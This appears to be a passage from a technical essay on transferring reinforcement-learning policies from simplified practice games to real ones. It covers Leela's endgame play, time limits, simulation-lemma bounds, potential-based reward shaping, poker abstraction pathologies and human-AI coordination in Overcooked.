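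Leela's users disagreed about whether this was a fault. In a 2020 forum thread, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, Dietrich Kappe, who had trained endgame networks for Leela, wrote that the results were good and only the aesthetics were not. Another user replied that giving up pieces does not lower a rating if the result stays the same. Warren D. Smith mentioned a game in which Leela gave up its queen in a drawn position. This made no difference to the result against a perfect opponent, but it removed any chance of winning through a fallible opponent's mistake.

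The developers addressed this by adding an output to the neural network that predicts how long the game will last. The release note *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduces it as the "moves left head". The search can then choose the shorter route to a win, which the developers hoped would reduce "shuffling", or moving pieces around without making progress. They also hoped that using the prediction in training games would teach the network to shuffle less by itself. In *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Pfannschmidt told users to expect much less shuffling with the new settings, but gave no figures.

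This is safer than a heavy discount as long as game length only breaks ties between moves that win equally often. If it counts for more, the program may again risk a win to finish sooner. According to one user in the forum thread, an earlier attempt to make the endgames look better made Leela weaker.

### Can the agent see the clock?

Many games and training programs have a time limit, and the best policy can depend on how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small game. The agent starts in a safe place, where it can stay for no reward or jump for 1 point. After jumping, it loses a point on every further step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the time left sees the same thing at every step, so it cannot learn when to jump, and its best policy is never to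 jump.

In another example from the paper, a car must advance nine places through a queue to reach an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, a car that never overtakes always reaches the exit, while one that always overtakes gets there only about 35% of the time. With ten steps left, a car that never overtakes has a 1% chance and one that always overtakes has about a 25% chance. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to take risks as it ran out. Agents that could not see it learned fixed mixtures of caution and risk that varied with the random seed used in training.

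Hiding the remaining time from an agent does the most harm when there is no discount. Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots with and without the remaining time as an input. With γ = 0.99, the agents without it often kept up with the others at first and then stopped improving. With γ = 1, their training often collapsed. One hopping robot learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for not falling over. So a designer who removes the discount to stop an agent from rushing should also let it see the clock. Straka and colleagues removed the discount in Generals.io and included the turn number in the agent's inputs.

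Some time limits exist only in training, to give the agent a fresh start and more varied experience. An agent that treats such a limit as the real end of the task can learn a policy that fails after that point. When the hopping robot's input included the time, it learned to throw itself forward just before step 300. This is the right policy if only the distance at step 300 matters, but a robot that has to keep going will fall over.

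Pardo and colleagues fixed this by changing what the agent learns from the last step. They added the agent's own estimate of the reward it would have earned after a timeout, which is usually counted as zero. With this change, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

### Waste or caution?

Many moves that look wasteful reduce the risk of losing. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, a losing approach according to a Go proverb. The moves gained only 4 points of territory and strengthened the opponent, but they kept the opponent's stones apart, and AlphaGo then gained a winning advantage. The slow attack in the example above is also the cautious choice, since it wins 20 more games per hundred.

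A designer can test whether a slow move is wasteful or cautious by taking positions where the agent chose one and playing each out many times in the target environment, half the time with the slow move and half with a quicker one. If the quicker move wins just as often, the delay was a waste under any objective that penalizes time. If the slow move wins more often, the designer has to weigh the extra wins against the extra time. When a win scores +1 and a loss −1, each additional percentage point of wins adds 0.02. The slow attack gains 20 percentage points, or 0.4, and takes 100 more steps, so it is worth choosing as long as the penalty per step is less than 0.004.

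A small test can easily miss the benefit of caution. Reliably detecting the difference between a 95% and a 94% win rate takes about 8,000 games with each move. The comparison can also be unfair to the quicker move if the agent has never learned to follow it up. It would be better to compare against a second agent, trained with a reward that penalizes time as the real game does.

Chess endgames with few pieces allow a cleaner test, because computers have solved them. The solutions, called tablebases, give the result of every position and the number of moves to checkmate. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela's moves in endgames with three or four pieces. With a strong network and 400 simulations a move, Leela made no mistakes with three pieces and 714 in about 20.6 million positions with four. A player this reliable has very little risk left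 to reduce, so caution could hardly justify a much slower win. But the study counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. It left moves that keep the win but delay checkmate for later work, so it doesn't show how many moves Leela wastes.

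## How much can be lost by moving a policy to the real game?

When a practice game and the real game have nearly the same rules, the loss from moving a policy between them has an upper limit. That limit is less useful the further ahead the agent has to look. A tiny difference in the rules causes very little loss if only the next ten steps or so matter, but if the next hundred matter, the agent can lose more than half of what the best policy would earn. By contrast, a designer can change the rewards a great deal without changing which policy is best, as long as the changes cancel out over a whole game.

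### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much one policy's return can differ between two similar environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on exploration. It assumes that the proxy and the target have the same states, the same actions and the same discount factor γ, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe how the environments differ:

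- ε_R is the largest difference in reward for the same action in the same state.
- ε_T is the largest difference in where an action leads. For each possible next state, take the difference between its probability in the proxy and in the target, ignore the sign, and add up the results. This sum is the L1 distance.

Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time in the proxy and 89.5% of the time in the target. The probabilities of success and failure each differ by 0.005, so the L1 distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.01.

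Write $V_T^\pi(s)$ for the return that a policy π earns on average in the target when it starts from state s, and $V_P^\pi(s)$ for the same thing in the proxy. The gap between them is the evaluation error. For every policy and every state,

$$\left|V_T^\pi(s) - V_P^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

To see why, let Δ be the largest evaluation error in any state, and follow the policy for one step in both environments. The rewards for that step differ by at most ε_R. At most ε_T/2 of the probability then leads to different states. No return can be below 0 or above 1/(1−γ), so this part adds at most ε_T/2 times 1/(1−γ). The rest of the probability leads to the same state in both environments, where the returns again differ by at most Δ. Everything after the first step shrinks by γ, so

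$$\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta.$$

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

If two environments have identical rewards and ε_T = 0.01, then with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.9 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.45, and the highest possible return is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 49.5 and the highest possible return is 100. Misplacing half a percentage point of probability can thus distort the return by 4.5% of the maximum when γ = 0.9 and by nearly half of the maximum when γ = 0.99.

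Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the bound grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Errors in the reward do less damage. If every reward is off by 0.01, the return is off by at most 0.1 out of 10 when about 10 steps matter and 1 out of 100 when about 100 do, which is 1% in both cases.

### From evaluation error to transfer loss

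The lemma compares one policy in two environments, while transfer loss compares two policies in one environment. To get from one to the other, add and subtract the returns that both policies earn in the proxy:

$$J_T(\pi_T^*) - J_T(\pi_P^*) = \big[J_T(\pi_T^*) - J_P(\pi_T^*)\big] + \big[J_P(\pi_T^*) - J_P(\pi_P^*)\big] + \big[J_P(\pi_P^*) - J_T(\pi_P^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy beats $\pi_P^*$ in the proxy. Each of the outer brackets is the evaluation error of a single policy. The transfer loss is therefore at most twice the largest evaluation error. (If training stops 0.2 short of the best return in the proxy, the loss can be up to 0.2 larger.)

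In the delivery game, where traffic made the short route slower than the long one, the three brackets are −1, −2 and 8, which add up to the loss of 5 minutes. The largest evaluation error is 8, so the doubled bound allows a loss of 16. The actual loss is much smaller because traffic slowed both routes. The loss gets close to the doubled bound only when the proxy scores the best target policy too low and its own best policy too high, both by nearly the largest evaluation error.

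For ε_T = 0.01, the doubled bound is 0.9 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, which is a useful guarantee. When γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of 100 and rules out almost nothing.

### Lobel and Parr's tighter bound

Part of the problem is that the original proof counts some errors more than once. If half a percent of play diverges between the two environments at every step, the proof counts all of it as lost after 200 steps and then keeps adding to the loss. But only play that still matches in both environments can diverge. Lobel and Parr show that at least a share of $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$ still matches after t steps, which in this example is about 37% after 200 steps.

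They use this to prove that

$$\left|V_T^\pi(s) - V_P^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\,(2 - 2\gamma + \gamma\,\epsilon_T)}.$$

The short proof above gives the same formula if its last term is γ(1−ε_T/2)Δ instead of γΔ, because the old error carries forward only when both games lead to the same state.

| γ | Highest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound, doubled |
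|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 | 1,666 |

The improvement is negligible for short horizons and large for long ones, where the original bound can exceed the highest possible return. No better bound on the evaluation error is possible without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with two environments that share a state. In the first, the state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the second, it gives slightly less and has a small chance at each step of moving the agent to a state that gives no reward.

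Their example shows that the evaluation error can be large, but not that the transfer loss can be. A variation shows that it can. Suppose a player chooses between two gold mines and then collects gold at every step, with γ = 0.99. In the real game, the north mine pays 1 a step forever. The south mine pays 0.67 a step and has a 0.5% chance of collapsing at each step, after which it pays nothing. In the practice game, the north mine has the risk of collapse instead. The L1 distance between the two games is 0.01 for each mine.

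| Mine | Return in practice | Return in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| North | 66.9 | 100 |
| South | 67.0 | 44.8 |

An agent that learns perfectly in the practice game chooses the south mine and loses 55 points out of 100, so the doubled bound of 66.2 is not far above a loss that can actually happen.

Most of the games discussed so far reward only the result. In such a game of H steps, a policy's chance of winning can differ between proxy and target by at most $1-(1-\epsilon_T/2)^H$. With ε_T = 0.01, this is 39 percentage points for 100 steps and 97 points for 730, the average length of a self-play game in Generals.io. Guaranteeing a win rate within 5 points of the best possible in a 730-step game would require a proxy that misplaces no more than about one part in 29,000 of the probability at each step. Hardly any deliberately simplified game will meet that standard. Such games often produce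 good policies anyway, which must be because their errors occur where they do no harm.

### What the lemma leaves out

Because ε_T is the maximum error over every state and action, a large error in one corner of the map can make the lemma's bound useless even if no good policy ever goes there. Luo and colleagues point out that this maximum is hard to measure. They give a version that uses the average error over recorded play instead, with an extra penalty for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the recordings. That bound also grows with the square of the horizon.

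A proxy that is more accurate on average can be worse for planning. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three versions of a program that learns to predict the next frame of a scene and plans with those predictions. The task was to move a point through a door between two rooms. The versions' one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For nearby goals, the more accurate versions did better. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than an agent moving at random. These results come from one small task, with a single training run for each version.

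A designer can measure only one of the two evaluation errors that make up the loss. Running the trained policy in both environments shows how far its score drops, but measuring the other error would require the best target policy, which the designer doesn't have. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in shops that choose their orders with a simulator. A shop that sells out doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If demand changes only for orders that the shop never places, it cannot detect the change from its own sales data. Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow with the square of the time that the system runs. For example, if an untried order gets slightly better every week, the weekly loss keeps rising, so the total grows faster and faster.

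The lemma also treats the opponent as part of the rules. If the practice opponent always retreats in some position and the real one always attacks, the next states don't overlap, and ε_T reaches its maximum of 2. The lemma doesn't cover an opponent who adapts to the agent, because the transition probabilities would no longer be fixed.

Finally, the lemma applies only if both environments offer the same actions. The cut-down StarCraft II in Two-Bridge has no buildings, so a policy that builds factories has no return there. A designer could add a build command to the proxy that does nothing, but the command would then lead to completely different states in the two games, and ε_T would again be 2.

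### When looking less far ahead helps

Since errors in the rules do more damage over longer horizons, an agent with an inaccurate model may do better if it plans less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound that shows the trade-off. They kept the discount factor of the real task, γ_eval, fixed and let the agent plan with a smaller one, γ. The agent knew the rewards but had to estimate the rules from n samples of each action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

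$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1−δ. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be best under some set of rules. The part before the plus sign is the cost of being short-sighted, which disappears when γ = γ_eval. The part after it is the cost of planning with wrong rules. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent gets more data.

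Short-sightedness can help because it reduces |Π_γ|, the number of policies that could be best under some set of rules. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the rules are (unless two rewards tie). As γ rises, the rules matter more, and more policies could be best. In a game with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best once γ is high enough. With more candidates, a mediocre policy is more likely to look best because of a fluke in the data. This is overfitting, as when someone fits an elaborate curve to a few noisy points.

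Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments of that size, with γ_eval = 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 short recordings of random play. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65 on average. They found the same pattern in a larger problem where the agent had the correct rules but could simulate only a limited number of futures before each move. There, a medium search depth worked best, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations.

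These errors came from small samples, whereas a designer's simplification stays wrong however much the agent practises. A shorter horizon may still help, but only if the simplification makes the agent too patient. In the earlier battle, the practice enemy never grows and the agent learns to wait four turns. If the agent discounts each turn by 0.75, it attacks at once, because waiting one turn raises its survivors from 6 to 7.5, but these count for only 5.7 after discounting. Attacking at once is also the best policy against the real enemy that gains two units a turn, so the transfer loss falls from 6 to 0. If the practice enemy had grown too fast instead, the agent would already have been attacking too early, and a shorter horizon could not have helped.

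Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, consider the earlier bounds too loose and derive one that depends on how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. If the actions have little effect, planning over a short horizon loses little. Their results suggest that shorter horizons may help particularly when the agent sees only part of the state, as in a game with hidden enemies. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that shortening the horizon isn't practical when the task is long and rewards are rare. In a game that rewards only the result, a short-sighted agent sees no reward to plan for until the game is nearly over.

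### Which reward changes are harmless?

By the simulation lemma, a large change in the reward could cause a large loss. For one kind of change, however, the loss is exactly zero. Let the designer give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how far ahead the agent is. Each move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

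Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This is potential-based shaping. The proof for a game of T steps is to add up the extra rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each potential, except those at the two ends, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero whenever the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and can't change their order. A policy that is nearly best under the shaped reward is also nearly best under the original one, falling short of the best return by the same amount.

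*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives an example of a shaping reward that breaks the guarantee. A bicycle has to move right along a row of positions to reach a goal. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. The bicycle then gains 2 points when it moves right and loses 1 when it moves left, so it gains 1 point every time it goes back and forth. With no time limit, it does better by never reaching the goal. With a visible time limit, the best policy is to go back and forth until there is just enough time left to finish.

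Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes this. Moving right still earns an extra 3, but moving left now subtracts an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. The problem it fixes occurred in a real experiment, which Klassen quotes. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

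The same mistake can teach an agent to mass units. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the designer adds 0.01 per turn for every unit the agent has. An agent with ten units that could win at once can double its return by waiting ten turns first. Under potential-based shaping, the agent would get a bonus only when its army grew, and would lose that bonus when the army shrank or the game ended.

It is easy to forget to take back the shaping reward when a time limit stops the game. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the potential must be zero at the time limit too, or the best policy can change. Suppose a win is worth 1 and an agent can reach the time limit with a big army and a potential of 1.5. If the training program doesn't take back the 1.5, the agent earns more by stalling than by winning.

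Ng and colleagues' theorem holds whatever the rules of the game are, and potential-based shaping is the only added reward with such a general guarantee. In a particular game, another bonus may be harmless if it is too small to change how the policies rank. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the result to games with several players, where shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged (the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). But shaping cannot correct other faults in the practice game. If the practice enemy never grows, waiting is the best policy there with or without shaping.

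### Why shaping still affects what an agent learns

The theorem is about which policies are best, but an agent with limited training may never reach one of them. Many agents learn by estimating the return from each action in each state and updating the estimate after every move. Wiewiora (2011) showed that such an agent, when given potential-based rewards, makes exactly the same updates as an agent without them whose starting estimates were higher by Φ(s). So shaping amounts to changing the agent's first guesses. With enough practice these stop mattering, but until then they influence which actions the agent tries and which it neglects. This is how Generals.io agents with different shaping weights could become such different players even though the weights did not change the best policies.

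Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid and set the potential of each square to the best return achievable from it. The best moves then earned 0 and all others earned less, so one step should have been enough to tell whether a move was good. But agents whose starting estimates were all 1 or all −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, every untried move looks better than those the agent has tried, so it has to try them all. The agent can also stick with the first mediocre move it tries, because estimates that start too low make the alternatives look worse. With starting estimates of 0.01, the agents learned quickly.

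On harder tasks, the benefit of potential-based shaping can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares ways of training a simulated humanoid robot to run. The robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary bonuses, but the results depended less on the size of the bonuses.

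## What if the opponent or partner is the simplified part?

The bounds for a fixed environment treat the other players as part of the rules. But a real opponent who finds a weakness can exploit it in every game, and a human partner may play differently from the copies of itself that an agent trained with. In poker, researchers can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win from a program trained on a simplified game.

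### Shrinking poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a computer examining three billion states a second would need ten years to visit each one once. The no-limit version, where players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. For years, the usual approach was to solve a smaller game, called an abstraction, and use its solution to play the full one.

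The designer can make the game smaller by sorting the 1,326 possible two-card hands into a few groups, called buckets, for example by their chance of winning. The program must then play every hand in a bucket the same way. In no-limit poker, the designer can also keep only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all of a player's chips.

Most programs solve the small game with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. Two strategies play each other repeatedly. After each round, the algorithm works out how much better each alternative action would have done and makes the better ones more likely. The average of the strategies across all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium of the small game.

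To play the full game, the program looks up the bucket for its hand and uses the probabilities stored there. It rounds any bet that isn't in the small game. If an opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, the program may treat this as a bet of four, and its count of the pot will then be wrong for the rest of the hand.

In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average as long as the players take turns in each seat. A strategy from the small game has no such guarantee in the full game. Its exploitability measures the shortfall:

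$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau).$$

Here u(σ, τ) is strategy σ's average winnings against an opponent who plays τ. The minimum is taken over every strategy τ available to the opponent in the full game, and v is what an equilibrium strategy wins on average against the opponent most damaging to it. Exploitability is therefore the transfer loss when the target is the full game against the opponent most damaging to σ.

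Judging a strategy by how it does against the worst possible opponent is cautious. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, gives a chess example. One move wins a pawn whatever the reply. Another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one. A player who plans for the worst opponent takes the pawn.

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A program that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so its exploitability averages 750. A program that always raises has an exploitability of 3,698. Professionals aim to win at least 50 thousandths of a big blind per game.

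### When a finer model gives a worse strategy

In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) prove that there is one case where adding detail to the agent's side of a simplified game never makes the agent's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. In this case, only the agent's side is simplified, and the opponent has all the information and actions of the full game.

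A refinement lets the agent distinguish everything it could distinguish before, and perhaps more, and keeps every action it already had. The agent therefore still has all its old strategies. With an unrestricted opponent, an equilibrium strategy is one that does best against its worst opponent, and the best choice from a larger set can't be worse than the best choice from a smaller one:

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{fine}}}\,\min_{\tau}\,u(\sigma,\tau)\;\ge\;\max_{\sigma \in \Sigma_{\text{coarse}}}\,\min_{\tau}\,u(\sigma,\tau).$$

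The proof requires the minimum to cover everything a real opponent can do. If the practice opponent is simplified too, the agent prepares only for the worst that opponent can do, and its strategy may fail against a real opponent with more options. Fujii (2023) states in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* that the theorem does not hold when the other player's information is also abstracted. The theorem also assumes that players never forget what they have seen, as Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, but many practical poker programs do forget.

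Waugh and colleagues used Leduc hold'em to test what happens without the theorem's guarantee. This poker game is small enough to solve exactly and uses a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The table gives the exploitability of the first player's strategy, in thousandths of the smaller bet per hand. A player who does not see everything knows only whether the shared card matches their own.

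| What the agent knows about its card | What the practice opponent knows about its card | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | 219 |
| King or not | Everything | 69 |
| King or not | King or not | 272 |
| Jack, queen or king | King or not | 401 |
| Jack, queen or king | Jack, queen or king | 360 |
| Everything | Jack, queen or king | 491 |

When both players could tell only whether they held a king, the agent's strategy was exploitable for 272. This rose to 360 when both could distinguish all three cards, and to 401 when only the agent could. An unrestricted agent that practised against a slightly limited opponent was more than twice as exploitable as an agent that couldn't see its own card until the shared card appeared but practised against an unrestricted opponent.

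The same thing happened when bets were simplified. In a no-limit version of the game, almost all of the exploitability came from simplifying the opponent. An agent that could only bet all its chips was exploitable for 5.7 when it practised against an opponent with every bet size, but for 238 when the opponent could also bet only all its chips. Letting both players make a pot-sized bet as well raised the figure to 373, although a game with four bet sizes brought it down to 94.

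Some of the variation is luck, because a small game can have many equilibria and the solver returns whichever it finds. In one case, it found a strategy exploitable for 346, when the best equilibrium of the same game was exploitable for only 233. But even with the best equilibrium chosen each time, letting both players distinguish all three cards raised exploitability from 272 to 358.

### A counterexample with two plans and four replies

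Waugh and colleagues also give an example small enough to work through by hand. The agent chooses between plans A and B, and at the same time the opponent chooses one of four replies. The numbers are what the agent wins.

| | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c | Reply d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Plan B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Let p be the probability that the agent plays B. It then wins an average of 7 against reply a, 2 + 8p against b, 8 − 3p against c and 6p against d. In the full game, replies c and d limit the average the agent can guarantee. That guarantee is highest when both replies give the same average, 8 − 3p = 6p, so p = 8/9 and the agent wins at least 5.33 on average against any reply.

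Now suppose the practice opponent has only replies a and b. The agent can guarantee 7 by playing B at least 62.5% of the time, and every such mixture is an equilibrium strategy in the simplified game. In the full game, the worst of these mixtures guarantees 3.75, and the best is the equilibrium strategy.

Adding reply c makes the practice game more accurate. Because c does well against B, the agent plays A more often, until b and c are equally damaging to it at p = 6/11.

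| Replies in the practice game | How often the agent plays B | What it expects to win at least | What it is sure of in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 62.5% to 100% | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| a, b, c | 54.5% | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| a, b, c, d | 88.9% | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The more accurate practice game gives a worse strategy than any equilibrium of the cruder one. In the cruder game, the opponent has neither reply c nor reply d, so the agent has no reason to move towards A. Adding c gives it a reason, but the practice opponent still lacks d, which is the reason not to play A too often.

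Giving the agent more options can do the same harm. If training limits the opponent to reply c, an agent with only plan B plays B, which guarantees it 5 in the full game. If the agent also has plan A, it plays A for a payoff of 8, but a real opponent replies with d and the agent gets nothing. The agents in CodeCraft similarly relied on their opponent's limits when they retreated damaged drones just far enough to be safe from copies of themselves, which couldn't choose their targets.

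### Overfitting in full-size poker

Nobody could check whether this happens in Texas hold'em until Johanson and colleagues found a fast way to calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against a program. The calculation takes 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors. They applied it to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. A perfect opponent would win 300 per game against the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, but 135 against Hyperborean. The match results barely showed this difference, since Hyperborean lost to Rockhopper by only 3 per game.

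Finer abstractions gave more encouraging results in limit hold'em than in Leduc hold'em. With each of four ways of grouping hands, larger abstract games consistently produced less exploitable strategies. A finer abstraction can make a strategy more exploitable, but in limit hold'em it usually seems to help.

As CFR kept training on the same model, the strategy became steadily less exploitable in the small game. In the full game, its exploitability fell at first and then slowly rose. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports this for two small games of about equal size. With one, full-game exploitability fell to 277 after about 45 minutes and then rose to 305. With the other, it fell to 241 within an hour and then rose to 289. The strategy was overfitting to the small game, and a designer who measured exploitability only there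 would see steady improvement.

Adding a deliberate error can even help. Johanson and colleagues had earlier solved a small game in which the winner received a bonus that doesn't exist in real poker. With a 7% bonus, the strategy's exploitability in the real game fell from 267 to 261. The result surprised them. They suggest that the false bonus may have hidden some of the errors from grouping hands, but they did not test this explanation.

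Waugh and colleagues' theorem suggests a remedy, which is to simplify only the agent and train it against an opponent that plays the unsimplified game. Storing such an opponent's strategy for CFR would take 140 terabytes of memory. The 2012 method, CFR-BR, reduces the opponent's side to about one gigabyte by sampling some of the shared cards each round, calculating the opponent's best play for the rest of that game, and then discarding it.

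| Small game | Exploitability with a simplified opponent | Exploitability with CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets | 289 | 61 |
| A 2011 competition program's game | 104 | 41 |

The agents had the same buckets in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from changing the opponent. With only two buckets, CFR-BR produced a strategy that fit on a floppy disk and was exploitable for 218. Most of the 2010 programs that Johanson and colleagues had measured were more exploitable.

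But the safer strategies won less against ordinary opponents. With 10 buckets, the CFR-BR strategy lost by about 25 per game to the strategy trained against a simplified opponent, and with 9,000 buckets it lost by about 18. Both CFR-BR strategies also did worse than their ordinary counterparts against a program that used a much finer small game. Preparing for the worst opponent means winning less against others, so which strategy is better depends on the opponent.

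Jeary and Turrini describe a way to get some of that profit back. The program starts with its safe strategy and keeps a running total of how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes. It switches to a riskier strategy, aimed at this opponent, only when the total covers the most it could lose by switching. On average, it therefore does no worse than the safe strategy's worst case.

### Better ways to group hands

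Most of the recent work improves the buckets instead of the opponent. Fu and colleagues show that the standard methods discard too much information because they use only what can still happen in a hand, not how it developed. On the last betting round of limit hold'em, about 2.4 billion situations differ by more than a swap of suits. Buckets based only on outcomes can distinguish at most 20,687 of them, far fewer than on the round before. Adding the history of the hand raises that limit to about 639 million. In experiments, buckets that included history gave better strategies.

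*KrwEmd* (2025) describes a grouping method along these lines. In tests reported in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025), it performed about as well as two older methods that ignore history, so telling more hands apart evidently does not guarantee a much better strategy. All three were clearly more exploitable than a method that replaces fixed buckets with a learned list of numbers for each hand.

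Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, group hands by their estimated value at each decision point in the full game. To get these estimates, they run CFR on the full game for as few as ten iterations. The resulting strategy is still poor, but the hands are already in almost the right order of value. This grouping separates hands that have the same chance of winning but different uses. For example, a player who holds the ace of hearts when three hearts are on the table knows that the opponent can't have the best flush, and can bluff more.

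In a game with two sets of shared cards, the new groups cut exploitability by up to 86% compared with grouping by the chance of winning. In ordinary poker endgames the reduction was at most 27%, and with 200 buckets and only ten rounds of preparation the method did slightly worse. The method works only if the full game is small enough to run for the preparation rounds.

A language model can propose groups of hands without solving anything. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a description of the game, asked it for features that matter, such as how likely a hand is to be overtaken, and had it score every hand on them. They then grouped hands with similar scores. With 100 groups, the resulting strategies were about 62% less exploitable than strategies built from groups based on expected hand strength, but with 20 groups they were 28% more exploitable. A conventional method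 that also considers how much a hand's strength may change still did better at 50 groups, the only size at which they compared the two. A simpler use of language, grouping poker hands by word embeddings, is less promising. In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), it beat random groups but lost to groups designed for poker.

Better groups make the practice game more faithful, but they usually simplify both players, so the theorem still gives no guarantee. The strongest poker programs moved from relying on a single simplified game to searching for a strategy during play. DeepStack beat professionals at no-limit hold'em this way. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) combines simplification with search. Its program learns a simplified game from its own play, with a limit on how many situations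 it must distinguish at once, and uses that game to look ahead. In large games without chance events, the program won up to 80% of games against the same agent without look-ahead.

### Overcooked: a partner who is not a copy

Practising with a simplified partner causes a different problem in cooperative games. A poker opponent's mistakes help an equilibrium player, or at least don't hurt, but a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game lower the score both players share. An agent that expects a perfect partner may be badly prepared for a real one.

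Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the team 20 points. In some kitchens the cooks get in each other's way, and in others neither can finish a soup alone.

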